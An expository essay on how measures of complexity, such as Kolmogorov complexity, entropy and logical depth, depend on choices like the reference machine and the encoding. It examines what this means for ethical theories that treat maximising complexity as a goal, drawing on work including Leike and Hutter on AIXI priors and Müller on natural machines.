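# How measures of complexity depend on the observer, and what this means for complexity as a goal

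## What it means to maximise complexity, and where choices enter the measure

Several philosophers and scientists hold that complexity is good in itself. On their view, a universe with more organised structure is better, whether that structure is found in humans, animals, machines or lifeless matter. Anyone who wants to act on this idea needs a quantity to maximise, and so a way of measuring complexity. Computer science and physics offer many measures, but each requires someone to make a choice before it gives a number, and that choice can affect which things count as complex.

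*Universal Ethics* (2019), a chapter by Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye, works out one version of the idea. Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that any valuing agent could adopt, whether a person, an organisation, a robot or an extraterrestrial, and that can assign a value to any physical object. They find the Universal Declaration of Human Rights too narrow because it would probably make no sense to a being in another galaxy and gives no guidance to an artificial agent in a virtual world.

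Vidal and Delahaye choose organised complexity as the foundation of their ethics. They measure it by logical depth, roughly the computing time needed to rebuild an object from its shortest description. They call this notion "purely syntactic and mathematical, without the need to refer to cognitive agents". A syntactic measure depends only on how symbols are arranged, not on what they mean to a reader. Earlier attempts at an information-based ethics relied on meaningful information, but Vidal and Delahaye think meaning is so hard to define that any ethics built on it would be unclear.

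They draw three imperatives from this. Agents should preserve organised complexity, so destroying the last copy of a book is worse than destroying one copy in a hundred. Agents should also increase it, which takes patience because deep objects cannot appear suddenly. Charles Bennett, who introduced logical depth in 1988, proved this in his "slow growth law". Finally, agents should recursively promote whatever preserves and increases organised complexity. A mathematician who proves a theorem works at level 0 of this recursion. Publishing the theorem in a book is level 1, founding a library to hold the book is level 2, and helping a government raise taxes for libraries is level 3.

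Solis (2022) makes a similar proposal in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* and lists related ones by Luciano Floridi, Robert Freitas and others. All of them extend ethical value to complex systems or to information in the physical sense.

Such views matter to the debate over whether AI may replace humanity. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor" to humans. It uses the name "AI successionists" for people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if that meant human extinction. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group, who also want posthumans to take over but want them to be transformed versions of ourselves.

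Vidal and Delahaye do not argue for any handover, and on their theory killing a person is wrong because it destroys a very deep structure. But the theory values humans as carriers of organised complexity and gives no separate value to their being human. The imperative to preserve gives them some protection, though it is unclear how much, because Vidal and Delahaye allow that losing an old structure matters less when something else keeps its function. They remark that nobody misses vacuum-tube computers. A successionist could use this reasoning, and it would carry special authority if organised complexity really were independent of any observer.

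### Strings, programs and K(x)

Logical depth and related measures apply to strings of 0s and 1s, so measuring an object requires an encoding, a rule that turns the object into such a string. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) encodes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, so the word ADABC becomes 0111010110. Another of his codes changes B to 01 and C to 011, so the same word becomes 0111001011.

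Vidal and Delahaye say that finite numerical objects translate into such strings without loss of generality, and this is fair for a digital text or a recorded piece of music. A forest becomes a finite numerical object only when someone decides what to record about it. A list of species, a map of every trunk and a file with the position of every leaf are three different strings, and nothing in the forest determines which one to use.

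A program is an input that makes a machine print something. A universal machine can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable translation. Python on a laptop with unlimited memory would be one. Bédard's examples of systems with the same power include the language Lisp, Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules) and the video game Minecraft. To compare the lengths of programs, we must choose a single universal machine, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and halt.

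A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million bits long, but a program that amounts to "print 01 a million times" produces it, so its K is tiny. The first ten billion decimal digits of pi would take 40 billion bits at four bits per digit, but a short program that sums the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …) for long enough prints them all. That program would run for an extremely long time, which affects logical depth but not K. The shortest program that prints a string of two million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the string itself.

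Most strings, like the coin tosses, can hardly be compressed. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻² programs shorter than n − 2 bits, so more than three quarters of the strings cannot be compressed by more than two bits. K is therefore highest for random noise, and a maximiser of K would fill the universe with it. For this reason Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, a companion paper on cosmic history, separate the random complexity that K measures from the organised complexity they value.

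### States, counts and entropy

Physicists start from the states a system could be in. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, explains the terms using five throws of a die. If the throws come up 4, 2, 6, 2, 5, that ordered sequence is the microstate, one of 6⁵ = 7,776 possible microstates.

Now suppose an observer ignores the order and notes only how many throws showed each face. Many microstates become indistinguishable, and the 7,776 collapse into 252 classes. An observer who notes only the average, or equivalently the total, is left with 26. Dividing the microstates into classes in this way is coarse-graining, and each class is a macrostate. (Korbel calls the face counts a "mesostate", an intermediate level, but nothing here turns on the difference.)

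Entropy, in the form that goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, is the logarithm of the number of microstates in the macrostate. For the same dice throws, its value depends on what the observer records. If the observer keeps only the face counts of the throws above, 60 orderings qualify and the entropy, using base-2 logarithms, is about 5.9 bits. If the observer keeps only the total, 19, then 735 sequences qualify and the entropy is 9.5 bits. If the observer keeps the full sequence, only one sequence qualifies and the entropy is zero.

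Solis uses a teenager's bedroom to explain the same idea. Far fewer arrangements of socks, lamp and rubbish count as tidy than as messy, so the tidy room has lower entropy. This comparison depends on sorting arrangements into "tidy" and "messy". If someone instead defined the macrostate as "every article within a centimetre of where it now lies", the messy room would have about as few arrangements as the tidy one.

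Entropy can also be defined when some states are more likely than others. It then applies to an ensemble, a set of possible states with probabilities, of which the actual state is one member. In Bédard's example, eight horses race with chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the remaining four, 1/64 each. The entropy is 2 bits, the minimum average number of bits per race needed to name the winners. A spectator who knows nothing about the horses and gives each the same chance is using a different ensemble, whose entropy is 3 bits. Watching a single race does not show which ensemble it belongs to.

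### Three kinds of free parameter

The reference machine, the encoding, the coarse-graining and the ensemble are all free parameters, meaning choices that a measure needs before it gives a number and that the measured object does not settle. Free parameters do not make a measure a matter of taste. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) accepts that physicists may choose different macroscopic variables and scales, and that this brings an "anthropomorphic" element into Boltzmann's entropy. It denies that this makes the entropy subjective, since the entropy still gives an objective answer to a question that interests humans. That reply is enough for a physicist, but someone who wants to maximise the quantity also has to know which of the many questions to ask.

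A free parameter's importance to a maximiser depends on how it changes the ranking of outcomes. An agent that can choose among several outcomes, and knows what each would be, picks the one with the highest score. Doubling every score, or replacing each with its logarithm, doesn't change which outcome that is.

When outcomes are uncertain, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. An agent that maximises the average score will choose a certain 5 over an even chance of 1 or 8, which averages 4.5. Squaring every score keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the certain outcome is then worth 25 and the gamble averages 32.5, so the agent takes the gamble. Only a change of unit or zero point is sure to leave such choices unchanged.

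Some free parameters only change the unit. Taking entropy with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms multiplies every value by about 0.69, so the same distributions maximise it. Other rescalings stretch the scale unevenly but keep the order. Korbel describes two generalised entropies, the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, which both contain an adjustable number q. When q is the same in both, each is an increasing function of the other, so they always rank distributions in the same order, though the differences between their values may not match.

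Changing the reference machine can do more. It can raise or lower K(x) by different amounts for different strings, but never by more than a fixed number of bits c, the additive constant. If one string is more complex than another by more than 2c bits on the first machine, it is also more complex on the second, because at worst the first string loses c bits and the other gains c. If c is 1,000 bits, a string of complexity 50,000 ranks above one of 40,000 on both machines, but strings of 40,500 and 40,000 may swap places. So whether a ranking is certain to hold on both machines depends on the size of c and on how close the competing options are.

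Other free parameters can reverse a ranking with no such limit. The table shows how coarse-graining does this, using two sequences of throws of five dice. Each cell gives the number of sequences that share the given feature and the resulting entropy.

| Throws | Entropy from face counts | Entropy from the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 5 sequences, 2.3 bits | 735 sequences, 9.5 bits |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60 sequences, 5.9 bits | 205 sequences, 7.7 bits |

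An agent told to prefer higher entropy picks the lower row if it looks at face counts and the upper row if it looks at totals.

The choice of q in the Tsallis entropy can also change which of two systems ranks as more diverse, because a higher q gives more weight to common events. For example, one meadow might have two equally common plant species, while in another, one species makes up 70% of the plants and three others make up 10% each. At q = 1, where the Tsallis entropy equals the Shannon entropy, the second meadow is more diverse, at 1.36 bits against 1. At q = 2, the first is more diverse, at 0.50 against 0.48.

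Vidal and Delahaye face a choice of this kind when they ask how to add up complexity. They divide the universe into components, such as humans, countries or galaxies, and list five quantities one could maximise: the depth of everything taken together, the sum of the components' depths, the depth of the poorest component, the depth of the richest, and the product of all the depths. The first two differ for a pair of identical books, which together have hardly more depth than one book, while the sum counts that depth twice. The other measures can also rank worlds differently. If one world has components of depth 9 and 1, and another has two components of depth 4, the first scores higher on the sum and the richest component, and the second on the product and the poorest component.

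Vidal and Delahaye leave open whether to maximise total, average or minimum complexity, and point out that a theory that maximises happiness faces the same choice. They are right, so the problem is not specific to complexity as a goal. But even an exact syntactic definition of depth leaves the goal incomplete, because it doesn't settle this choice. The division into components is also a choice, and so is the starting point of an object's history, a problem Vidal and Delahaye raise themselves. For a human being, that starting point might be birth, the origin of life or the origin of the universe.

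The largest choice is the measure itself. Wiesner and Ladyman (2020), in *Measuring complexity*, argue that complexity is a collection of features, such as disorder, feedback and memory, and that any single number captures only some aspect of it. Eric Chaisson, for instance, measures complexity by the energy that flows through a system per unit of mass. Vidal and Delahaye reject this measure partly because it gives a painting a complexity of zero, an objection that already relies on what people value. Gell-Mann and Lloyd prefer effective complexity, the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. Using it requires deciding which features are regularities and which to treat as random or incidental. Vidal and Delahaye accept that an ethics built on another conception of complexity would lead to "somewhat different results".

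Anyone who adopts complexity as a goal therefore faces two questions. The first is whether the acceptable settings of the free parameters give similar enough top-ranked futures for "maximise complexity" to guide an agent at all. The second is whose judgement sets the parameters. Mathematics or physics might single out settings that every agent, human or extraterrestrial, has reason to accept. Or the settings might come from the interests and values of whoever does the measuring.

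## Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine is easier to defend mathematically than the choice of any other free parameter. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved the invariance theorem, which limits how much K can change when the machine changes. Bédard, as is usual, therefore drops the machine from the notation. Someone who wants to maximise K, or a quantity built on K such as logical depth, will probably rely on the same theorem. How much it helps them depends on how long the strings are, how close the competing options are, and what they do with the numbers.

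### Why K changes by at most a constant

K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x when U is the reference machine. The theorem is that for any two universal machines U and V there is a number c, depending only on U and V, such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c bits for every string x.

Suppose someone writes a Python interpreter in Lisp, and it is b bits long. Adding any Python program to the end of this interpreter gives a Lisp program with the same output. So the shortest Lisp program that outputs a string x is at most b bits longer than the shortest Python program that does. Similarly, if a Lisp interpreter written in Python has length a, the shortest Python program for x exceeds the shortest Lisp program by at most a bits. The two lengths therefore differ by at most c, the larger of a and b. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the same c works for strings of any length.

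Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, make this exact by constructing a universal machine U from a numbered list of all possible machines. U counts the zeros before the first 1 in its input, finds the machine with that number and runs it on whatever follows the 1. If V is machine number e, then putting e zeros and a 1 in front of a program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + e + 1 for every x. If V can run other machines in the same way, exchanging U and V in the argument gives the opposite inequality, with its own constant. The two inequalities together are the invariance theorem.

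The proof also shows that c depends on how the machines are ordered and named. If V is machine number 1,000,000 on the list, naming it with zeros takes 1,000,001 bits. Bédard uses a shorter name, which gives the length of the number as a run of ones, then a zero, then the number itself. This takes 39 bits for the same machine. Whoever builds U chooses the order of the list, and a different order would change both figures.

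The theorem does not hold for every machine that can run any program. Bédard describes one that reads each program as a row of ones whose length is the program's number, so a 20-bit program takes more than a million ones. Its program lengths grow exponentially with those of U, so no constant bounds the difference. The LessWrong post *turing complete vs turing universal* describes the requirement as being able to "lock in" a machine, meaning that a fixed opening stretch of input must make U read every later bit as V would. Anyone who cites the theorem in support of a complexity goal is therefore excluding some machines that can run any program.

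### Two rigged machines

The theorem allows some strange machines. Let r be a string of 1,000 bits that U cannot compress, so K_U(r) is 1,000. Define a machine V that prints r on the input "1". On any input that starts with 0, V ignores the 0 and runs U on the rest.

V is universal because it can do everything U can, using programs one bit longer. For every string other than r, K_V(x) = K_U(x) + 1, but K_V(r) = 1. On U, r is among the most complex strings of its length, while on V no string is simpler. The string itself is the same, but its thousand bits are now built into the machine, so the program doesn't have to contain them.

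Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe the same manoeuvre and say that it lets one "bury" complexity inside the machine. For any two strings with K(s₁) < K(s₂), they point out, someone can construct another universal machine that reverses the order. (Delahaye is also the co-author, with Vidal, of the ethics built on organised complexity.)

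V can run U's programs with one extra bit, but U can run V's programs only with an interpreter that contains r, and r takes 1,000 bits. The constant c between the two machines is therefore about 1,000 bits, even though they differ by only one bit on every other string. Building a longer string into V would raise c further, so no upper limit on c covers all pairs of universal machines.

V removes a string from the top of the ranking, which makes little difference to a maximiser because many other incompressible strings remain there. A bigger problem would be a universal machine on which a string of zeros counts as more complex than any other string of its length, a possibility Delahaye and Zenil mention. One such machine, Z, works as follows. If the input is a 1 followed by any 1,000-bit string except the one that is all zeros, Z prints that string. If the input starts with 1,001 zeros, Z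 skips them and runs U on the rest. The table compares the three machines, assuming that U has a 50-bit program for printing 1,000 zeros.

| String of 1,000 bits | K on U | K on V | K on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 50 | 51 | 1,051 |
| r | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Another incompressible string | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

On the reference machine Z, every 1,000-bit string has a complexity of exactly 1,001 bits, except the string of all zeros, which has a higher complexity. An agent told to produce the most complex 1,000-bit string, as measured on Z, would therefore produce 1,000 zeros.

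Z is also much easier to describe than V. Its definition fits in a few lines and contains no long string, so U needs only a short interpreter for it. But Z needs 1,001 extra bits to run any of U's programs. Someone who checked only how hard a proposed machine is to describe would therefore reject V and accept Z, while someone who checked only how easily it runs ordinary programs would do the reverse.

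### How large a gap has to be

Under the 2c rule, a lead of more than 2c bits on one machine survives the move to another. A more exact rule keeps the two directions apart. Let a be the number of extra bits that V needs to run U's programs, and b the number that U needs to run V's. If x leads y by more than a + b bits on U, x must still be ahead on V:

K_V(x) ≥ K_U(x) − b > K_U(y) + a ≥ K_V(y).

The sum a + b is never more than 2c, and it gives a sharper test when a and b are very different. For U and the machine V with r built in, a is 1 and b is 999, so a gap of more than 1,000 bits guarantees that both machines rank the two strings in the same order, while the 2c rule would require more than 1,998. The sharper test is close to the best possible, because a gap of 995 bits can reverse. A string y with K_U(y) = 5 is 995 bits simpler than r on U, but on V it is more complex than r, at 6 bits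 against 1.

The same inequality limits how much an agent can lose by maximising complexity on V when its choice is scored on U. If the agent picks the available string that scores highest on V, that string scores at most a + b bits below the best available score on U. If the gap were larger, the string that scores best on U would also score higher on V, and the agent would have picked it. So with ordinary machines and very long strings, an agent that maximises complexity on V gets nearly the highest possible score on U.

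That guarantee covers the score but leaves the choice of string almost completely open, because nearly all strings score close to the maximum. The counting argument that ruled out saving more than two bits on most strings works for any number of bits c, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2ᶜ has a program shorter than n − c bits. For c = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand, and for c = 20, fewer than one in a million.

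Suppose the complexity of any string differs by at most c = 1,000 bits between machine U and another machine. Among strings of a million bits, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ have a complexity below 999,000 bits on U. If U also has a very short program that copies the rest of the input, no string's complexity on U is much greater than its length. Nearly all the strings then have complexities within a band slightly more than 1,000 bits wide. Any two strings in that band are less than 2,000 bits apart, so the 2c rule doesn't settle which is more complex, and the answer can depend on the machine.

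An agent that maximises K, with every string available, would choose among random strings near the maximum. The differences in K between these strings are small enough that a change of reference machine can erase them. Two descriptions of the future might both score within 0.1% of the maximum and have almost nothing else in common. But agents can rarely choose from every string. If an agent can bring about only a dozen futures, and their complexities differ by billions of bits, the choice of reference machine is very unlikely to change their ranking.

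The same counting limit applies to every machine, including a rigged one. Delahaye and Zenil note that no language can compress all strings at once. A machine like V can therefore give unusually short programs to only a few strings. Z gets round this restriction because, without shortening any programs, it lengthens the short ones until the simple strings lose their advantage.

### The constant in bits

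Kolmogorov complexity is defined only up to the constant c. In a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov conceded that one could remove this uncertainty by picking a particular machine, but doubted that anyone could do so "without explicit arbitrariness". He still supposed that "reasonable" machines would give estimates that differed by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". The complexity of a text such as *War and Peace* would then be, for practical purposes, a definite number.

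The arithmetic supports him for *War and Peace*. The novel has roughly three million characters, so at two bits per character a compressed version would take about six million bits. A constant of 500 bits is less than 0.01% of that.

Real interpreters are about as small as Kolmogorov guessed, at least in languages built to be compact. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, John Tromp presents a programming language that he designed to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. It is based on the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, and it meets the "lock in" requirement by reading the first part of the input as a program and the rest as that program's data. Its universal machine, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits. In a variant that reads whole bytes, Tromp wrote an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands. So a string's shortest program in Tromp's byte language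 is never more than 829 bits longer than its shortest Brainfuck program. A bound in the other direction would require an interpreter for Tromp's language written in Brainfuck, which he leaves "as an exercise for die-hard Brainfuck programmers". That interpreter might well be much longer, so 829 bits may not bound the difference in both directions.

Small changes in the design of the reference machine also change the constants in complexity bounds. *The Limits of Mathematics*, a collection of working Lisp programs by Chaitin, gives explicit versions of bounds that theorists usually state with an unspecified constant. In its version of Lisp, the complexity of a string of length n is at most 2n + 140 bits. An alternative version of the collection uses a Lisp dialect that requires parentheses around two expressions that the first leaves bare. This adds four seven-bit characters to the program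 behind the bound, which becomes 2n + 168 bits. The overhead in a tighter bound rises from 441 bits to 525 between the two versions, so both constants grow by about a fifth.

Each of these figures is an upper limit. A shorter interpreter might exist, and the true constant might be smaller than even the shortest interpreter. Nobody has a general way to find the true constant, because K is uncomputable, meaning that no program can return the complexity of every string.

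For short or simple strings, a few hundred bits is a lot. Tromp gives a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones, and the Brainfuck interpreter is fifteen times as long as that program. Delahaye and Zenil stress such cases and conclude that the constant "plays a major role in the actual evaluation" of K. Bédard calls the constant irrelevant for strings that are large enough. Both claims are right because they concern different strings. But Bédard's holds only if someone fixes the two machines before letting the strings grow. Someone who can choose the machine after seeing the strings can always build one that contains a longer string, so no length is large enough.

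The need for storage is a practical obstacle to that kind of cheating, but not in every case. To build a 10²⁰-bit description of a future into V, an engineer would have to store 10²⁰ bits. A machine like Z needs no such storage, because the instruction to skip 10²⁰ zeros is short.

Even for long strings, the choice of machine can matter if the quantity being maximised is the sum of the complexities of many separate things. Vidal and Delahaye list summing over components as one option for organised complexity, and K can be summed in the same way. Changing the machine changes the K of a world by at most c bits if the world is measured as one enormous string, but by up to a billion times c if it is measured as a billion components.

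Suppose two worlds each contain a billion objects. In world A, every object has a complexity of 5,000 bits on U. In world B, every object has a complexity of 5,500 bits and contains the same incompressible passage of 1,000 bits, as organisms might share a stretch of genetic code. On U, world B's objects have a higher total complexity by half a trillion bits. Now consider a machine that resembles U but has the passage built in, as real programming languages have libraries built in. On this machine, each object in world B drops to about 4,500 bits while those in world A barely change, so world A's total is higher by half a trillion bits. Yet the two machines still differ by at most about 1,000 bits on any single object.

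### Prediction and action

The best argument for ignoring the choice of machine comes from prediction. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting the next item in any sequence. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this method solves, in principle, the problem of how to generalise from experience.

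The weights depend on the reference machine, but this hardly matters. If a deterministic program generates the sequence, the total number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes, after which the data outweigh the initial bias. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, therefore concludes that compression and prediction work for any choice of universal machine.

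Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts on its predictions. AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, starts with a universal prior, a set of weights like Solomonoff's over all the computable environments it might be in. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, counting later rewards for less. An invariance theorem is impossible because an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave badly forever.

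Leike and Hutter's main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program could follow, however foolish. They then define an environment that behaves exactly as the agent would ordinarily expect for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives a reward of zero for ever, a state they call hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a large weight and shrinks the weight of everything else by a factor ε.

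With ε at 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that any departure from the policy leads to hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the most it can expect from departing is about 0.0099. If it expects more than 0.01 from following the policy, it never departs. The hell environment and the ordinary ones are indistinguishable until the agent departs, so its confidence stays at about 99 percent. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the policy guesses every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. AIXI with the matching prior follows this policy forever and does worse than random guessing.

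Leike and Hutter tabulate the interpreters for their rigged machines. With ε at 0.01, the rigged machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. For the ordinary machine to run the rigged machine's programs, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, with some fixed overhead. For a simple policy such as "do nothing", in a language as compact as Tromp's, that plausibly comes to several hundred bits. Kolmogorov's test for reasonable machines, that they differ by hundreds of bits, might therefore not exclude this one.

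AIXI is sensitive to the choice of reference machine partly because it uses K in an exponent. For an agent that simply maximises K, changing the machine changes the score of a string by at most a constant c bits. AIXI gives an environment a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity, so a change of c bits can multiply the weight by 2ᶜ, which is about a thousand when c is ten. Anyone who uses K to define a quantity to maximise therefore has to check how the formula transforms the constant.

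Leike and Hutter also examine an intelligence measure that uses the same weights, proposed earlier by Shane Legg and Hutter. It defines an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, when built with one machine and scored with another, can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure is mathematically precise, but it gives no fixed ranking of agents until someone chooses a machine.

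These negative results have limits. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts sequences well despite a dogmatic prior, since threats about the distant future don't affect it. In some classes of environment where no mistake is permanent, an agent that plans far enough ahead ends up acting optimally. Making the agent explore can also help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever the reference machine. They have reservations, because such an agent must take actions that it already believes to be very expensive or dangerous.

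Exploration could correct a complexity maximiser's beliefs, but not the reference machine in its goal. An agent that departs from its policy and doesn't land in hell learns that its prior was wrong. But if its goal is to maximise K as measured on Z, and it therefore fills its memory with zeros, its observations will confirm that the memory is full of zeros and none will count against Z, because which machine should measure program length is not a fact about the environment. A goal that uses K therefore needs a sensible machine from the start. Leike and Hutter call their own rigged machines unnatural and ask what a natural one would be like, but they report no accepted answer.

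## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

V, which has a random string built in, and Z, which needs 1,001 zeros before any ordinary program, both look contrived. If a definition of "natural" excluded such machines and left only one, or a group so similar that their differences never mattered, K would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. Theorists have tried several definitions.

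### Short interpreters

Rathmanner and Hutter call a universal machine natural if it has no extreme biases, meaning that it doesn't make arbitrary, intuitively complex strings look simple. As a test, they suggest checking whether some agreed reference machine has a short interpreter for it. V fails because any interpreter for V has to contain r. They compare such cases with a programming language whose inventor hid a long string behind the name of one variable. The string reappears when someone translates a program that uses the variable into assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor.

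Z passes because it is easy to describe. Under a stricter version, the "short compiler assumption", any two natural systems have short interpreters for each other. Z and U then can't both be natural, because Z needs 1,001 extra bits to run U's programs, but the assumption doesn't determine which to reject.

Rathmanner and Hutter admit that their test needs a machine that everyone already accepts, that there is no consensus on one, and that looking for the most natural machine to fill the role is circular. They think the problem is probably unsolvable in principle and unimportant in practice, because all the machines that pass the test will give nearly the same K.

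### Machines that emulate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to avoid this circularity by comparing all machines at once. He starts from the asymmetry between machines like U and V, where V can emulate U (run its programs) far more easily than U can emulate V. If unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate, a random process in which machines keep emulating one another should spend most of its time on natural ones. The share of time it spends on each machine could then serve as that machine's weight. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give every string a probability, and minus the logarithm of that probability would be a measure of complexity that refers to no particular machine.

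After a universal machine reads one bit, it behaves like some machine that reads only the rest of the input. V becomes U after a 0 and a machine that can only print r after a 1. At least one of the two bits always leads to another universal machine. If only one does, the process chooses that bit, and if both do, it chooses by coin toss. It then repeats this step with the new machine.

A walk that starts at V therefore moves to U at once. It can return to V only if the coin tosses produce an interpreter that contains r, which will practically never happen.

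This process is a Markov chain, because the next step depends only on the present state. The weights exist if the chain has a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to one and that a further step leaves unchanged. The long-run shares then settle at the same values wherever the walk begins.

Müller proves that the chain on all universal machines has no stationary distribution. His proof uses a machine M₁, which he compares to a computer virus. M₁ reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block contains only zeros, M₁ runs U on the rest of the input. Otherwise it moves on to the next block. M₂ is the machine that M₁ becomes after passing the first block, M₃ is the one it becomes after passing the second, and so on. These machines are all different, and they are all universal because a block of zeros always leads back to U.

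Random bits fill a block of length i with zeros with probability 2⁻ⁱ. The chance that the walk never goes back to U is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.289. So a walk that reaches M₁ has at least about a 28.9% chance of moving along the series M₂, M₃, M₄ … forever. Since a walk can get from any universal machine to any other, this one escape route makes the long-run share of every machine zero.

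Z shows the same difficulty more simply. Once the walk reaches Z, it needs 1,001 steps to return to U, because any 1 on the way would lead to a machine that is no longer universal. A version of Z that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ zeros takes perhaps twenty more bits to describe, so the walk reaches it about a million times less often, but then stays for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Longer waits take so few extra bits to describe that the average time to return to U is infinite, which is incompatible with a stationary distribution. Müller's premise holds for V, which is unnatural and hard to emulate, but fails for Z, which is unnatural but easy to emulate.

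Restricting the set of machines can restore the distribution. In Müller's example, every machine is altered to switch to a chosen home machine whenever a marker, such as a particular string of ten bits, appears in its input. The walk can no longer get stuck at the virus, because at any point the next ten bits have at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of spelling the marker. The home machine therefore gets at least 1/1,024 of the total weight, and infinitely many other machines share the rest.

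Within such a set, the probability of a string no longer depends on where the walk started, and some quirks of single machines cancel out. If the set contains, for every machine, a partner that flips all its output bits, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability, although any one machine may favour one of them. Under some further conditions, the result is exactly the weighted average Müller was looking for. But the probabilities still depend on the marker and home machine chosen for the set.

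### Renaming and the choice of encoding

Müller shows that his method can't identify which of these restricted sets, if any, is the right one. A computable permutation is a rule that a program can carry out and that exchanges strings for one another without losing any, such as flipping every bit. Suppose the same permutation is applied to the output of every machine in a set. If machine C emulated machine D after certain opening bits, the altered C emulates the altered D after the same bits. The walk runs exactly as before, so the altered set has a stationary distribution whenever the original did.

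A set would have no altered rivals only if it already contained the altered version of each of its machines, for every permutation. But then each string would have the same probability as every string that a permutation can turn it into. There are infinitely many of these, so their equal, positive probabilities would add up to more than one. Any set that works therefore has rivals that work equally well.

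Müller interprets this physically. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, someone has to write the state down as a string. They can list the particles' positions or velocities first, and can choose among several number formats. Any two lossless encodings are related by a computable permutation, so applying such a permutation to the outputs of all machines has the same effect as renaming the objects that the strings describe.

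For example, a permutation could swap r with the string of 1,000 zeros and leave every other string unchanged. Applying it to U's outputs gives r a complexity of 50 bits and the string of zeros a complexity of 1,000 bits. One can describe the result equally well as a rigged machine that reads ordinary files or as an ordinary machine that reads files with two names exchanged.

Renaming also prevents the short compiler assumption from singling out a natural machine. Applying the same permutation to the outputs of every machine leaves the lengths of their interpreters unchanged. So for every family of machines with short interpreters for one another, there is a second family with interpreters of the same lengths, in which the complexities of r and the zeros are swapped. Comparing interpreter lengths within each family can't show which family is natural.

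Renaming can change K by at most the length of a program that carries out the renaming. Moving the velocities in front of the positions takes a short program, so it changes K very little. Swapping r with the zeros takes a program of about a thousand bits. Accepting only encodings that short programs can translate into one another would be reasonable, but it would still require choosing a first encoding and a machine on which to measure the programs.

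Rathmanner and Hutter also discuss encodings, meaning the code on the input side. Two universal machines that always give the same output for the same input assign the same K to every string, however they are built. The choice of universal machine therefore affects K only through the code its input uses to name the machine to simulate. Rathmanner and Hutter find it easier to argue for a natural code than for a natural machine, but concede that the core problem remains. A complexity goal also needs a code on the output side, to turn forests or galaxies into strings, and a natural way of numbering machines wouldn't supply one.

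Theorists have settled one question about codes for mathematical reasons, namely how a program marks its end. In the original 1960s theory, a machine could detect the blank after a program's last bit, so the blank acted as a third symbol. Bédard explains that theorists changed this in the 1970s by requiring every program to mark its own end in bits. This simplifies the central theorems and gives a finite value for the probability that random input produces a given string. It also raises the complexity of most strings of around a million bits by some twenty bits or more, and the increase grows with length, so no constant bounds it.

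### The smallest machine

One might instead choose the universal machine with the fewest parts. The usual candidates are Turing machines, imaginary computers with a fixed number of internal states that read and write symbols along a tape. Their size is commonly measured by multiplying the number of states by the number of symbols. *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines* (Calude, 2009) lists some of the record holders. Marvin Minsky's machine has 7 states and 4 symbols, a product of 28. Later machines have 5 states and 5 symbols (25) or 4 states and 6 symbols (24). Claude Shannon showed that two symbols are enough if the machine has enough states, so designers can trade one for the other.

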